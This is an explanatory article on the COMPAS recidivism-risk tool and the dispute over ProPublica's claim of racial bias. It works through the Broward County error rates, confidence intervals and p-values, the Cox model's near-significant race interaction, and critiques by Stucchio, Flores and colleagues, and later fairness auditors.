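# Statistical significance and racial bias in the COMPAS recidivism dispute

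## The COMPAS tool, the Broward County data and ProPublica's claim

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software made by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Courts, jails and probation departments in the United States use it to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. It became widely known when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an article for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, reported that its scores were biased against Black defendants. Northpointe denied this, outside critics attacked ProPublica's statistics, and the dispute became a standard case in algorithmic fairness, the study of when automated predictions treat groups of people justly. ProPublica released its data with the article, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) describes them as perhaps the most widely used dataset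 in that field.

COMPAS is still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) examined four years of the tool's predictions at a county jail in New Mexico.

### What goes into a score

Tim Brennan, who taught statistics at the University of Colorado, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. They sold it to the Toronto conglomerate Constellation Software in 2011. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Brennan wanted an instrument that covered the major theories of why people commit crimes and measured a person's needs, such as drug treatment or housing, as well as their risk of reoffending. He later testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, though judges in Wisconsin and elsewhere began seeing the scores at sentencing.

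The full questionnaire has 137 items. Some come from criminal records and the defendant answers the rest, including whether a parent ever went to prison, how many friends use illegal drugs, and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. No item is about race, but several correlate with it. Brennan told ProPublica that leaving out everything that correlates with race, such as poverty and joblessness, would make the score less accurate.

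The method for turning the answers into a score is a trade secret. Northpointe gave ProPublica the outline of its formula, which includes education and employment, but not the calculation. Not all 137 items count towards the risk score. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected to a journal article that had treated them all as inputs, and explained that most of them measure needs and are not used to predict risk.

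COMPAS produces a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The score is a decile, which ranks the person against a reference population, so a 7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A defendant before trial receives separate scores for general recidivism, violent recidivism and failure to appear in court. The dispute concerns the general recidivism score, which is what "COMPAS score" means here.

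### How Broward County used it

The sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, which includes Fort Lauderdale, began using COMPAS in May 2008. Its jails were crowded and had been overseen by a court-appointed monitor since 1994, and the office hoped to avoid building another jail by finding defendants whom judges could safely release. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010), a study by Florida State University criminologists for the sheriff, describes the routine. Staff interviewed people at the main jail through the night, taking about twenty minutes per person, including record checks. They used only some of COMPAS's 22 scales, including criminal involvement, history of violence, residential instability, substance abuse and education. The judge at the first appearance hearing received the results and decided whether the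 defendant would wait for trial in jail.

The scores also affected how closely the pretrial office supervised people after their release. The office combined the three scores into one. Someone with a combined score of 1 to 5 had to report in person every other month and phone in weekly. A score of 6 or 7 meant monthly visits and twice-weekly calls, and for scores of 8 or higher the office recommended electronic monitoring.

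It is hard to say how much the scores influenced the judge, and Blomberg and colleagues could not determine it in 2010. John Hurley, the judge who handled most of these hearings, told ProPublica that he had found the scores helpful when he was new but had not relied on them "in a couple years". ProPublica's error figures therefore measure how often the labels were wrong, not how often a judge kept someone in jail because of a wrong score.

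*Machine Bias* reports that the county scored nearly everyone it arrested, but the Florida State figures show 94,253 jail bookings between January 2009 and June 2010 and only 9,408 COMPAS assessments in 2009. Even allowing for the longer period covered by the booking figure, most bookings produced no score. Those not scored included people likely to post a low bond quickly, people the booking desk released with a notice to appear, people who refused the interview, and many of those booked at three satellite sites without pretrial staff. Coverage may have improved by 2013, but the Broward data are not a cross-section of everyone arrested in the county.

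### Scores, records and the meaning of recidivism

ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published with ProPublica's article, describes the methods. The sheriff's office gave ProPublica the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters dropped scores from probation, parole and other later stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. They used jail and prison records to determine how long each person had been locked up, and the sheriff's classifications for race.

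ProPublica then had to define reoffending. Northpointe's user guide describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, and ProPublica adopted that window. It counted new offences that led to a jail booking and came after the crime for which the person had been scored. It left out traffic tickets, some violations of municipal ordinances, arrests for missing a court date, and later charges for earlier crimes. Offences as minor as driving with an expired licence could still count. "Recidivism" in these data thus means a new arrest or charge on record within two years, which excludes unreported crimes but includes arrests of innocent people.

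ProPublica did not run all its analyses on the same people, and readers who compare figures across the dispute often trip over this.

| Analysis | People | Black | White | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6,172 | 3,175 | 2,103 | Two-year outcome known, and details of the original case found |
| Error tables | 7,214 | 3,696 | 2,454 | Two-year outcome known |
| Survival model | 10,314 | 5,147 | 3,569 | Also people with less than two years of follow-up |

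Logistic regression estimates how each of several factors shifts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, here the outcome of getting a medium or high score. One of ProPublica's factors was the seriousness of the original charge, so this analysis could include only people whose case the reporters had located, by looking for an arrest or charge within 30 days of the assessment. The error tables needed no such detail and could take in about a thousand more. (A slip in how ProPublica applied the two-year rule, which Barenstein found, inflates the recidivism rates in these files but hardly alters the false positive and false negative rates.)

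The survival model, a Cox proportional hazards model, compares how quickly groups reoffend, excluding time behind bars. It follows each person from the day of the score until the first new offence or the end of the records. Someone followed for only 16 months still contributes 16 months of data, so ProPublica did not need to drop that person.

### The two-by-two table

To count errors, ProPublica sorted the ten scores into two groups. It kept the low label and merged medium and high into "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. The counts here cover Black and white defendants and leave out the 1,064 people in the file who belong to other groups.

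| | Low | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Almost all the figures in the dispute are ratios of these counts. The base rate is the share of a group that reoffended, regardless of score. It was 51.4 percent for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39.4 percent for white defendants (966 of 2,454).

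The false positive rate is the share of people labeled higher risk among those who did not reoffend. It was 44.8 percent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of people given a low score among those who did reoffend. This rate was higher for white defendants, at 47.7 percent (461 of 966), than for Black defendants, at 28.0 percent (532 of 1,901).

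The positive predictive value is the share of people COMPAS marked as higher risk who went on to reoffend. It was 63.0 percent for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59.1 percent for white defendants (505 of 854).

The 805 Black defendants who were labelled higher risk but did not reoffend were 44.8 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 37.0 percent of the Black defendants labelled higher risk. For the 349 white defendants in the same position, the figures were 23.5 and 40.9 percent. Black defendants fare much worse on the first measure, and white defendants fare slightly worse on the second. ProPublica confused the two measures in a reply to Northpointe that July, when it wrote that 45 percent of Black "higher risk defendants" were misclassified, against 23 percent of white ones. Those figures are false positive rates, which are percentages of the people who did not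 reoffend.

The statement in *Machine Bias* that the tool "correctly predicts recidivism 61 percent of the time" causes a similar confusion. The 61 percent is the positive predictive value for all defendants together. COMPAS labelled 4,716 of 7,214 people correctly, or 65 percent, when both low and higher risk labels are counted.

Northpointe objected that merging the medium and high categories inflated the false positive rate. Merging them does raise the rate. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as risky, the false positive rates were 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, compared with 45 and 23 percent when medium scores were included. The disparity remained at the higher cut-off, however, and the ratio between the two groups' rates rose from just under two to about three.

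### p-values and confidence intervals

A different sample of a few thousand defendants would have produced slightly different percentages, and part of the dispute was about whether chance alone could explain a racial difference. A confidence interval is the range of true values that the data are compatible with at a stated level, usually 95 percent. For example, ProPublica checked its record-matching on 400 randomly drawn cases and found errors in 3.75 percent of them, with a margin of 1.8 points either way, so the true error rate plausibly lay between about 2 and 5.5 percent. The 95 percent level means that if one drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value.

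A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 5.7 percent of the time, so p is 0.057. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so 60 heads just misses and 61 heads, with a p of 0.035, qualifies. A different cutoff would also have worked, since its purpose is to keep people from reading too much into every fluctuation.

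People often misread p-values in two ways. One mistake is to read a p of 0.057 as a 5.7 percent chance that the coin is fair. The other is to assume that a small p means a large effect. P also depends on the amount of data, so 5,100 heads in 10,000 tosses is significant at the 5 percent level even though the share of heads is only one percentage point above half. The estimate and its confidence interval show how large the effect is. A 95 percent interval for a difference excludes zero in roughly the cases where p is below 0.05, so the two methods usually lead to the same conclusion about significance.

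### What ProPublica claimed, and who answered

*Machine Bias* appeared on 23 May 2016. Its subheading described "software used across the country to predict future criminals" as "biased against blacks." The article opened with two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter, scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with armed robbery convictions who had shoplifted tools, scored 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for another theft. In the table's terms, Borden is a false positive and Prater is a false negative.

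ProPublica reported that the formula was "particularly likely to falsely flag black defendants as future criminals", at "almost twice the rate as white defendants", while white defendants "were mislabeled as low risk more often than black defendants". These claims rest on the false positive and false negative rates, and the counts support them. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to receive a higher score, even after adjusting for criminal history, later recidivism, age and gender. It called the separate violence score "remarkably unreliable" because only 20 percent of the people it flagged were later charged with a violent crime.

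ProPublica's counts showed unequal false positive rates. Whether that amounts to bias depends on how one thinks a fair score should treat each group, and ProPublica used the word "biased" in its article without arguing that point.

Northpointe had already disputed the analysis in a letter that the article quotes. It then published a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that the scores were equally predictive for both races. In a company statement, *Response to ProPublica*, equivant "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. In a rejoinder circulating by July, criminal justice researchers Lowenkamp and Bechtel and a co-author also argued that ProPublica had reached the wrong conclusion.

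ProPublica published two replies the same month, one for general readers and one on method, both listed in its *July 2016 Archive* (2016). The second, *Technical Response to Northpointe*, addressed the company's objections one by one and conceded one outright error, overlapping time intervals for four people in the data on violent recidivism. ProPublica said the error did not affect the results. In September, a journal of the federal courts published the final version of the rejoinder.

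Also in 2016, the blogger Chris Stucchio wrote *almost statistically significant*, which focused mainly on ProPublica's survival model rather than the definition of fairness. A key racial term in that model had a p-value of 0.057.

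## The critique that the racial difference was not statistically significant

ProPublica used a survival model to test whether a COMPAS score is equally informative for Black and white defendants, and obtained a p-value of 0.057. That result is too weak to count as a finding against the tool, as ProPublica treated it, or as proof that there was no racial difference, as critics treated it. The model also did not test whether the score makes Black defendants look more dangerous than they are, which was the question most readers took away from the article.

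### What the Cox model compares

A Cox model compares hazards. The hazard is the rate at which people who have not yet reoffended do so at a given moment. If 1,000 people have gone 100 days without a new charge and two are arrested the next day, the hazard on that day is 0.002. Hazards rise and fall over time, and the model does not specify how. It assumes only that the ratio between two groups' hazards stays constant, and it estimates that ratio, called the hazard ratio.

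The model excludes time behind bars, so someone jailed halfway through the follow-up has two or more rows in the data, and ProPublica's output lists 13,344 observations for 10,314 people. Nobody is counted twice, because each person has only one row on any given day. Berkeley D-Lab's *Bias in the algorithm* reruns the analysis, showing its code, and gets the same hazard ratios after dropping 32 rows with impossible dates.

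ProPublica first fitted a model with the score label as the only predictor. People with high scores reoffended at 3.5 times the rate of people with low scores. Northpointe's validation study had found a ratio of 5.6, but both figures mean that the score has some predictive value.

The disputed model adds race, and it adds interaction terms for race and score together. Without those terms, the model would force the step from a low to a high score to be the same size for everyone. With them, the step can be larger for one race than for another. These are the estimates for Black and white defendants:

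| Term | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.279 | 0.061 | 0.0000045 |
| Medium score | 0.843 | 0.071 | far below 0.001 |
| High score | 1.284 | 0.084 | far below 0.001 |
| Black and medium score | −0.173 | 0.091 | 0.0578 |
| Black and high score | −0.190 | 0.100 | 0.0574 |

The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray by chance. Each coefficient is the natural logarithm of a hazard ratio, and white defendants with low scores are the baseline. A group's hazard relative to that baseline is e (about 2.718) raised to the sum of the coefficients that apply to the group.

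For white defendants, the high-score and low-score groups differ only by the high-score coefficient, so the hazard ratio is e^1.284, or 3.61. For Black defendants, the coefficient for being Black applies to both groups and cancels out, but the interaction term applies only to the high-score group, so the ratio is e^(1.284 − 0.190), or 2.99. The interaction term accounts for the whole difference between the two ratios, because it multiplies the ratio for Black defendants by e^−0.190, or 0.83. The same steps for medium scores give 2.32 for white defendants and 1.95 for Black defendants.

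ProPublica called the high-score interaction "almost statistically significant" and concluded from the difference between 3.61 and 2.99 that "the score is performing differently among racial subgroups." In its technical reply to Northpointe, it reasoned that if a high score goes with a larger increase in risk for one race than for the other, the score does not mean the same thing for both.

ProPublica also reported that a similar model for the violence score produced no significant interaction. That result is weak evidence that there was no difference, because a model with few cases in one group could easily miss a real one. ProPublica's error table for violent crime contains 736 reoffenders, compared with 3,251 in the table for all crime, and only 77 of the 736 were white defendants with a medium or high score.

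### Stucchio's argument

Stucchio took the title of his post from the phrase "almost statistically significant". He starts with a general test for bias, which fits a new model to predict the outcome from a score and a person's race. If the score is unbiased, race adds no information once the score is known, so its coefficient will be close to zero. If the score is biased, the race coefficient will correct for the bias. He demonstrated this on invented data in which a score measured people's ability with some noise. When he subtracted half a point from Black people's scores, the race coefficient was 0.21. Without the deduction it was 0.04, which he attributed to chance.

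He then claimed that ProPublica "ran the exact analysis" he had described, but with a Cox model instead of linear regression. He identified the model's interaction terms as the ones that measure bias. Their z-values (the coefficient divided by its standard error) are −1.900 for high scores and −1.897 for medium scores, both closer to zero than the ±1.96 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. He concluded that the score is "probably not biased against any particular race" and later wrote that any racial bias "cannot be distinguished from random chance".

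Stucchio also concluded from the table that the score predicts reoffending well, citing the z-value above 15 for a high score. He further concluded that Black defendants have a much higher recidivism rate than average, citing the coefficient for being Black, which has a z-value of 4.586.

In the rest of the post, Stucchio accused ProPublica of dishonesty. He claimed that it ran the right test, got an unwelcome result and left it out of the article, offering more than ten anecdotes and 13 photographs instead. He feared that politicians would respond by returning the decisions to human judges, whom he considered more biased than any algorithm.

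### The call for a stricter threshold

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a similar argument in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the rejoinder published in the federal courts' journal that September. It was the fifth of their five criticisms. They pointed out that even trivial differences can reach significance in a large sample, so a researcher with more than 10,000 defendants should demand stronger evidence than usual. They suggested a threshold of 0.001. ProPublica had instead accepted a p-value above even 0.05, which Flores and colleagues attributed to "data torturing", a term for working over data until something publishable turns up. The value they quoted, 0.0578, belongs to the medium-score interaction. They acknowledged that they had not estimated the survival models themselves.

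Flores and colleagues are right about large samples, but a stricter threshold is an odd remedy. A p-value already takes the amount of data into account. When there is no true difference, p falls below 0.05 in about 5 percent of samples, whether they contain 100 people or 10,000. The way to tell whether a difference is too small to matter is to look at its size. They themselves called effect sizes with confidence intervals a "preferable option", but they gave no interval for this interaction.

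The sample is not especially large for this purpose. The precision of the interaction depends on how many people reoffended in each of four groups. In the two-year file that Flores and colleagues used, 408 white and 473 Black defendants reoffended after a low score, and 162 white and 634 Black defendants did so after a high score. As a rule of thumb, the squared standard error is the sum of the reciprocals of these counts. That gives a standard error of 0.11, close to the 0.100 that ProPublica got from its larger file. The 162 white defendants account for half of the sum, so their small number limits the precision even though thousands of people had low scores.

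### Why a near miss does not establish equality

The 95 percent confidence interval for the high-score interaction runs from −0.386 to 0.006, which is the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the white hazard ratio is held at 3.61, the Black ratio could be anywhere from 2.45 to 3.63. That range barely includes equal ratios, and it also includes a Black ratio about a third smaller than the white one.

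An interaction of −0.38, twice the estimate, fits the data as well as an interaction of zero, because both are 1.9 standard errors from the estimate. If the p-value were a reason to believe that the two ratios are equal, there would be just as much reason to believe that the Black ratio is 2.47. ProPublica's Black ratio of 2.99 also narrowly missed significance, since 2.97 would have been significant with the same standard error.

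A threshold of 0.001 makes the problem worse. If the true interaction were exactly −0.190, samples of this size would produce a p-value below 0.05 a little under half the time, and below 0.001 only about 8 percent of the time. Failing to reach the 0.001 threshold therefore does not show that there is no difference.

The American Statistical Association had warned against this inference two months before ProPublica published. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) presented six principles negotiated by a group of statisticians. It states that a conclusion does not become true on one side of a threshold and false on the other. It also states that a relatively large p-value is not evidence that there is no effect, since many other hypotheses may fit the data equally well or better. Wasserstein (2019) repeated that nobody should believe an effect is absent just because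 it was not significant.

The statement also doesn't support ProPublica's "we can conclude". According to Wasserstein and Lazar, a p-value near 0.05 on its own is only weak evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. Even under the best-fitting interaction, the data are only about six times as likely as they would be with no interaction. That is a reason to suspect a difference and perhaps to look for it in another county's records.

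ProPublica's method page also reports a result that should have made ProPublica more cautious. Concordance, the share of pairs of defendants whom the score ranks in the right order, was 62.5 percent for white defendants and 62.3 percent for Black defendants, so by that measure the score sorts both groups almost equally well. The two measures can disagree because the groups are distributed differently across the risk categories. White defendants cluster in the low category, and the categories don't rank defendants who share one, so a larger gap between categories does not necessarily produce more correct rankings.

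### Separating people and overstating their risk

If a larger sample had clearly established the interaction, it would mean that the score separates higher-risk from lower-risk people less sharply among Black defendants than among white defendants, not that it exaggerates Black defendants' risk. Testing for exaggeration requires comparing Black and white defendants with the same score, which the model's coefficients also allow. The table gives each group's hazard relative to white defendants with low scores.

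| Score label | White | Black | Black hazard divided by white hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Medium | 2.32 | 2.58 | 1.11 |
| High | 3.61 | 3.95 | 1.09 |

At every risk level, Black defendants reoffended faster than white defendants. If the score overstated Black defendants' risk, they would have reoffended more slowly. The ratio of the reoffense rate among high scorers to the rate among low scorers is smaller for Black defendants because Black defendants with low scores reoffended at a higher rate than white defendants with low scores.

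The hazard ratios for high versus low scores, 3.61 for white defendants and 2.99 for Black defendants, look quite different, yet high scorers in both groups were rearrested at similar rates. In the file that Flores and colleagues analysed, 29 percent of low-scoring white defendants and 35 percent of low-scoring Black defendants were rearrested within two years. In a Cox model, the share of high scorers without a new arrest is the low scorers' share raised to the power of the hazard ratio. For white defendants, 0.71 to the power of 3.61 is 0.29, which implies that 71 percent of high scorers will be rearrested. For Black defendants, 0.65 to the power of 2.99 is 0.28, which implies 72 percent. The actual rates were 73 and 75 percent.

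Berkeley D-Lab mistakenly took its analysis, with the same two hazard ratios, to show that COMPAS "does overpredict" reoffending by Black defendants. ProPublica made a similar mistake with likelihood ratios in its technical reply. A likelihood ratio is the number by which a higher-risk label multiplies the odds that someone will reoffend. It was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, from which ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. The inference fails because the two groups started with different odds. The label raised the odds from 0.65 to 1.45 for white defendants and from 1.06 to 1.70 for Black defendants, so a Black defendant with the label is more likely to reoffend than a white defendant with it. ProPublica's own predictive values confirm this, at 63 percent for Black defendants and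 59 percent for white defendants.

In the same reply, ProPublica wrote that after adjusting for age, gender and prior crimes, "black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable white defendants." This claim does bear on whether the scores overstate Black defendants' risk. It compares people with the same age and record as well as the same score, so the difference could exist even though Black defendants reoffend faster at each score overall. The difference would matter to a judge who has the defendant's record, but it does not change what the label alone predicts. It is also a separate result from the interaction with the p-value of 0.057.

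The confusion continued in August 2016 on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a discussion under a file posted by the data scientist Abe Gong (abegong, 2016). Jeff Larson of ProPublica wrote there that the score "over predicts" the risk of Black defendants, and pointed to the 805 who were labelled higher risk and did not reoffend. Gong replied that a score is statistically biased when average outcomes differ from what it predicts, and that false positive rates cannot show this. He asked whether ProPublica was claiming statistical bias or calling the score unfair in some other sense. Larson told him to look more closely at the published articles.

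### The race term that was significant

Stucchio's own test uses the coefficient for race itself, not the interaction terms, which his invented data do not contain. He set out the rule for interpreting this coefficient in an earlier post, *let that be your last battlefield* (Stucchio 2016), where he used college grades as the outcome. A positive coefficient means that the inputs are biased against the group, a negative one means that they are biased in its favour, and zero means that they are unbiased. For rearrest, the signs are reversed because a high value is a bad outcome. A positive coefficient then means that members of the group reoffend more than their scores suggest, so the score is too lenient with them.

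In ProPublica's model that coefficient is 0.279, with a p-value of about five in a million, which is below even the 0.001 threshold that Flores and colleagues wanted. The hazard ratio is 1.32, with a 95 percent interval from 1.17 to 1.49. So Stucchio's test does detect a racial bias in the score, in favour of Black defendants.

Stucchio read the coefficient as a difference in base rates. But base rates don't depend on scores, while this coefficient compares Black and white defendants who all have low scores. In his earlier post, he correctly explained that a regression cannot distinguish a biased input from a real difference between groups that the inputs fail to capture. This is a partial defence, since it would have justified leaving the cause open. But under either explanation, Black defendants with low scores were rearrested more often than white defendants with low scores, and he cannot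 use the test to clear the score of bias while setting aside the one race coefficient that the test is about.

The case for understatement also has weaknesses. Because the model contains interactions, the coefficient of 0.279 applies only to people with low scores. Among people with high scores, the model estimates that Black defendants reoffend 9 percent faster, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives an interval from 6 percent slower to 28 percent faster. The interval for medium scores is about the same, so the data are compatible with no racial gap at either level.

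The labels are also coarse. "Low" covers scores from 1 to 4, and white defendants' scores cluster towards the bottom, so among defendants labeled low, white defendants are more likely to have a 1 and Black defendants a 3 or 4. This probably explains some of the 32 percent gap. When ProPublica replaced the labels with the ten scores, overall concordance rose from 63.6 to 66.4 percent, so the labels do leave out relevant differences. Flores and colleagues, who used the ten scores and adjusted for age and gender, found no significant race term.

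### Whether ProPublica left the result out

Stucchio's complaint about ProPublica's main article is accurate, because the article does not mention the Cox model, the interaction or the p-value. But the article links to the method page, which lists both interaction p-values next to the coefficients, and Stucchio took his own table from ProPublica's published analysis. His description of a newsroom that alludes to statistics and conceals the results fits poorly with these facts.

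Stucchio also overrated the Cox model's importance when he called it ProPublica's "primary model". The article's claims rest on the error rates and the logistic regression, and a non-significant interaction in a survival model affects neither. At times he wrote as if the Cox model were the algorithm accused of bias, assuring readers that it has no inclination towards racism, when it is the method ProPublica used to examine COMPAS.

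He missed a more serious omission. ProPublica stated on its method page that Black defendants reoffended at higher rates in every risk category, but left this out of the article. The article's table gives the false positive rates in a row called "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", and most readers of that row would guess that a Black defendant with a higher-risk label was less likely to reoffend than a white defendant with the same label.

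## Which racial differences in the data pass a significance test

The racial gaps in false positive and false negative rates are far too large for chance to explain. Among people with low scores, Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants, and chance is also unlikely to explain this smaller gap. The gap in positive predictive values is almost exactly at the conventional threshold for significance, and whether it passes depends on which of ProPublica's files one uses.

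Stucchio complained that nobody had tested the error rates for statistical significance, so the table "may or may not be evidence of bias." He was right that ProPublica published the rates without p-values or confidence intervals. But it also published the counts, so anyone can run the test with a few lines of arithmetic.

### Testing the four rates

The false positive rate was 44.85% (805/1,795) for Black defendants and 23.45% (349/1,488) for white defendants, a difference of 21.4 percentage points. The standard error of this difference measures how much it could vary by chance.

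For a proportion p among n people, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.0117 for Black defendants and 0.0110 for white defendants. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.0161. Dividing the difference, 0.2139, by 0.0161 gives a z-value of 13.3, far above the 1.96 needed for significance. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.2139 plus or minus 1.96 × 0.0161, or 18.2 to 24.5 percentage points.

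The same steps work for the other rates. The intervals, z-values and p-values in this table are arithmetic on ProPublica's counts, not published results.

| Rate | Black | White | Gap in points (95% interval) | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 (18.2 to 24.5) | 13.3 | far below 0.001 |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | −19.7 (−23.5 to −16.0) | −10.3 | far below 0.001 |
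| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% | 3.8 (−0.03 to 7.7) | 1.94 | 0.052 |
| Low scorers who did not reoffend | 65.0% | 71.2% | −6.1 (−9.4 to −2.9) | −3.7 | 0.0002 |

To answer Stucchio's question, the gaps in error rates are not due to chance. Even at the low end of the interval, the gap in false positive rates is 18 points.

The difference in positive predictive value is much closer to the significance threshold, with a p-value of 0.052. Some textbooks calculate the standard error by assuming that both groups share one rate, which gives 0.050 instead, but whether a tool is fair should not depend on the choice of formula.

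The choice of file matters more. Flores and colleagues used the smaller file, which leaves out people whose original case the reporters could not locate. Their counts give positive predictive values of 65.0 percent for Black defendants and 59.5 percent for white defendants, a gap of 5.5 points (interval 1.2 to 9.7, p = 0.012). Anyone who treats 0.05 as the boundary must conclude that the tool has equal predictive values in the larger file and unequal ones in the smaller, although most of the people are the same. The other conclusions hold in both files. In the smaller one, the false positive gap is 20.3 points (z = 11.8), and the gap among low scorers is again 6.1 points (z = 3.5).

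These tests treat the defendants as independent draws from a larger population of similar people, and they account only for random sampling variation. They do not account for mistakes in the records, such as wrong name matches or the error in the two-year rule that Barenstein found. That error inflates recidivism rates, including the positive predictive value, which is the recidivism rate among people labeled higher-risk. With a p-value this close to 0.05, such an error could matter as much as sampling variation.

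Northpointe also tested the rates, and the appendix to its critique gives ratios of the white rate to the Black rate, so a ratio of 1 means equality. For the false positive rate, the ratio is 0.523, with a 95 percent interval from 0.471 to 0.581. That interval is far below 1, so Northpointe's own figures rule out chance as the explanation for the gap that ProPublica reported. For the positive predictive value, the ratio is 0.939, with an interval from 0.880 to 1.00. The upper limit is about 1.0015 before rounding, so the interval barely includes 1 and the difference narrowly misses statistical significance.

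### The regressions of Flores and colleagues

Flores and colleagues tested for bias using logistic regressions that predicted whether each of 5,278 Black and white defendants had a new arrest within two years. In a model with only age, gender and race, the odds of rearrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. When they added the COMPAS score, this odds ratio fell to 1.09 and was no longer statistically significant. Each extra point on the score multiplied the odds by 1.30.

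A further model added an interaction between race and score, which had an odds ratio of 0.99 and was also not significant. The researchers concluded that a given score "translates into roughly the same likelihood of recidivism" for Black and white defendants.

They advised reporting confidence intervals but gave none for these terms, and they marked significance with asterisks instead of p-values. We can estimate the missing figures from each model's fit. Adding race raised the chi-square fit statistic from 804.42 to 806.13. An increase of 1.71 for one extra term corresponds to a p-value of about 0.19 and implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.96 to 1.24 for the race odds ratio. So the data are compatible with no racial difference at a given score, age and sex, and also with odds 24 percent higher for Black defendants. Adding the interaction raised the statistic by only 0.06, which corresponds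 to a p-value of about 0.8.

### Why the regressions and the Cox model give different answers

ProPublica's Cox model had a highly significant race term and an interaction that just missed significance, but the regressions had neither. The regressions differ from the Cox model in several ways, and the published counts show how much some of these differences matter.

Adjusting for age and sex seems to account for much of the change in the race term. Without that adjustment, Black defendants have higher odds of rearrest under every label in Flores and colleagues' counts, with odds ratios of 1.33 for low scores and 1.13 for both medium and high. The precision-weighted average is 1.24, with a z-value of 3.5. Flores and colleagues wrote that they got the same results with the three labels as with the ten scores, so the finer scale probably didn't make the race term statistically insignificant.

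In their model, older people were less likely to be rearrested than younger people with the same score, and women were less likely to be rearrested than men. If the Black defendants were younger than the white defendants, or more often male, adjusting for age and sex would attribute part of the racial gap to those factors. The adjusted race term then measures whether race helps predict rearrest once the score, age and sex are known. Flores and colleagues' own standard was whether a given average score corresponds to the same average arrest rate for both races, and testing that requires the unadjusted comparison.

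The race term in the Cox model applies only to low scorers, while the odds ratio of 1.09 for race is an average over all scores.

The two-year counts and the Cox model differ mainly in how precisely they estimate the interaction. A two-year outcome counts someone arrested after 20 days the same as someone arrested after 700, while a Cox model uses the timing. The Cox model also had more people, 8,716 Black and white defendants compared with 5,278. Making the Cox model's comparison of high and low scores on the two-year counts, without adjusting for age or sex, gives an interaction of −0.16 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.19. The Cox model's estimate is −0.19, with a standard error of 0.10. The estimates are similar in size, though only roughly comparable because odds and hazards are different scales. The standard error is nearly twice as large for the two-year counts, so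 an interaction that narrowly misses significance in the Cox model has a p-value of 0.4 there. Much of the imprecision comes from one small group, the 61 white defendants with high scores who were not rearrested.

### Later tests of the predictive values

Statisticians have since used the Broward data to test methods of fairness auditing, which checks a model's performance across groups using its predictions and the outcomes rather than its inner workings. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, pointed out that Northpointe's side had shown only that the difference in predictive values was not significant. They wanted a bound on how large the difference could be.

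The bootstrap draws thousands of new samples from the data, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies among them. For the 2,525 Black and white defendants with a higher-risk label in the smaller file, it gave 90 percent confidence that the Black defendants' rate of reoffending was at least 1.87 percentage points above the white defendants' rate. This supports Northpointe on the direction of the gap but counts against the stricter claim that the predictive values were equal.

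Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the larger file in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* and reached the same conclusion. Their 95 percent interval for the gap, 1.8 to 5.8 points, excludes zero but is too narrow. It is almost exactly the interval one gets by treating the white rate of 59.1 percent as a known constant. They also gave 2,174 as the number of Black and white defendants with a higher-risk label, but that figure includes only the Black defendants with that label.

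The white rate comes from only 854 people and contributes 72 percent of the variance of the gap. When the uncertainty in that rate is included, the interval for the gap runs from −0.03 to 7.7 points, as in the table above. Tang and colleagues' result therefore does not settle whether the gap in the larger file is due to chance.

### Testing many groups at once

Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If there are no true differences and someone runs 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the probability that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. An auditor who splits defendants by race, sex and age soon has more than 20 groups to compare.

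One remedy is to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm across all the tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the four rates in the table above, the threshold becomes 0.0125. The racial differences in the two error rates and among low scorers still pass easily.

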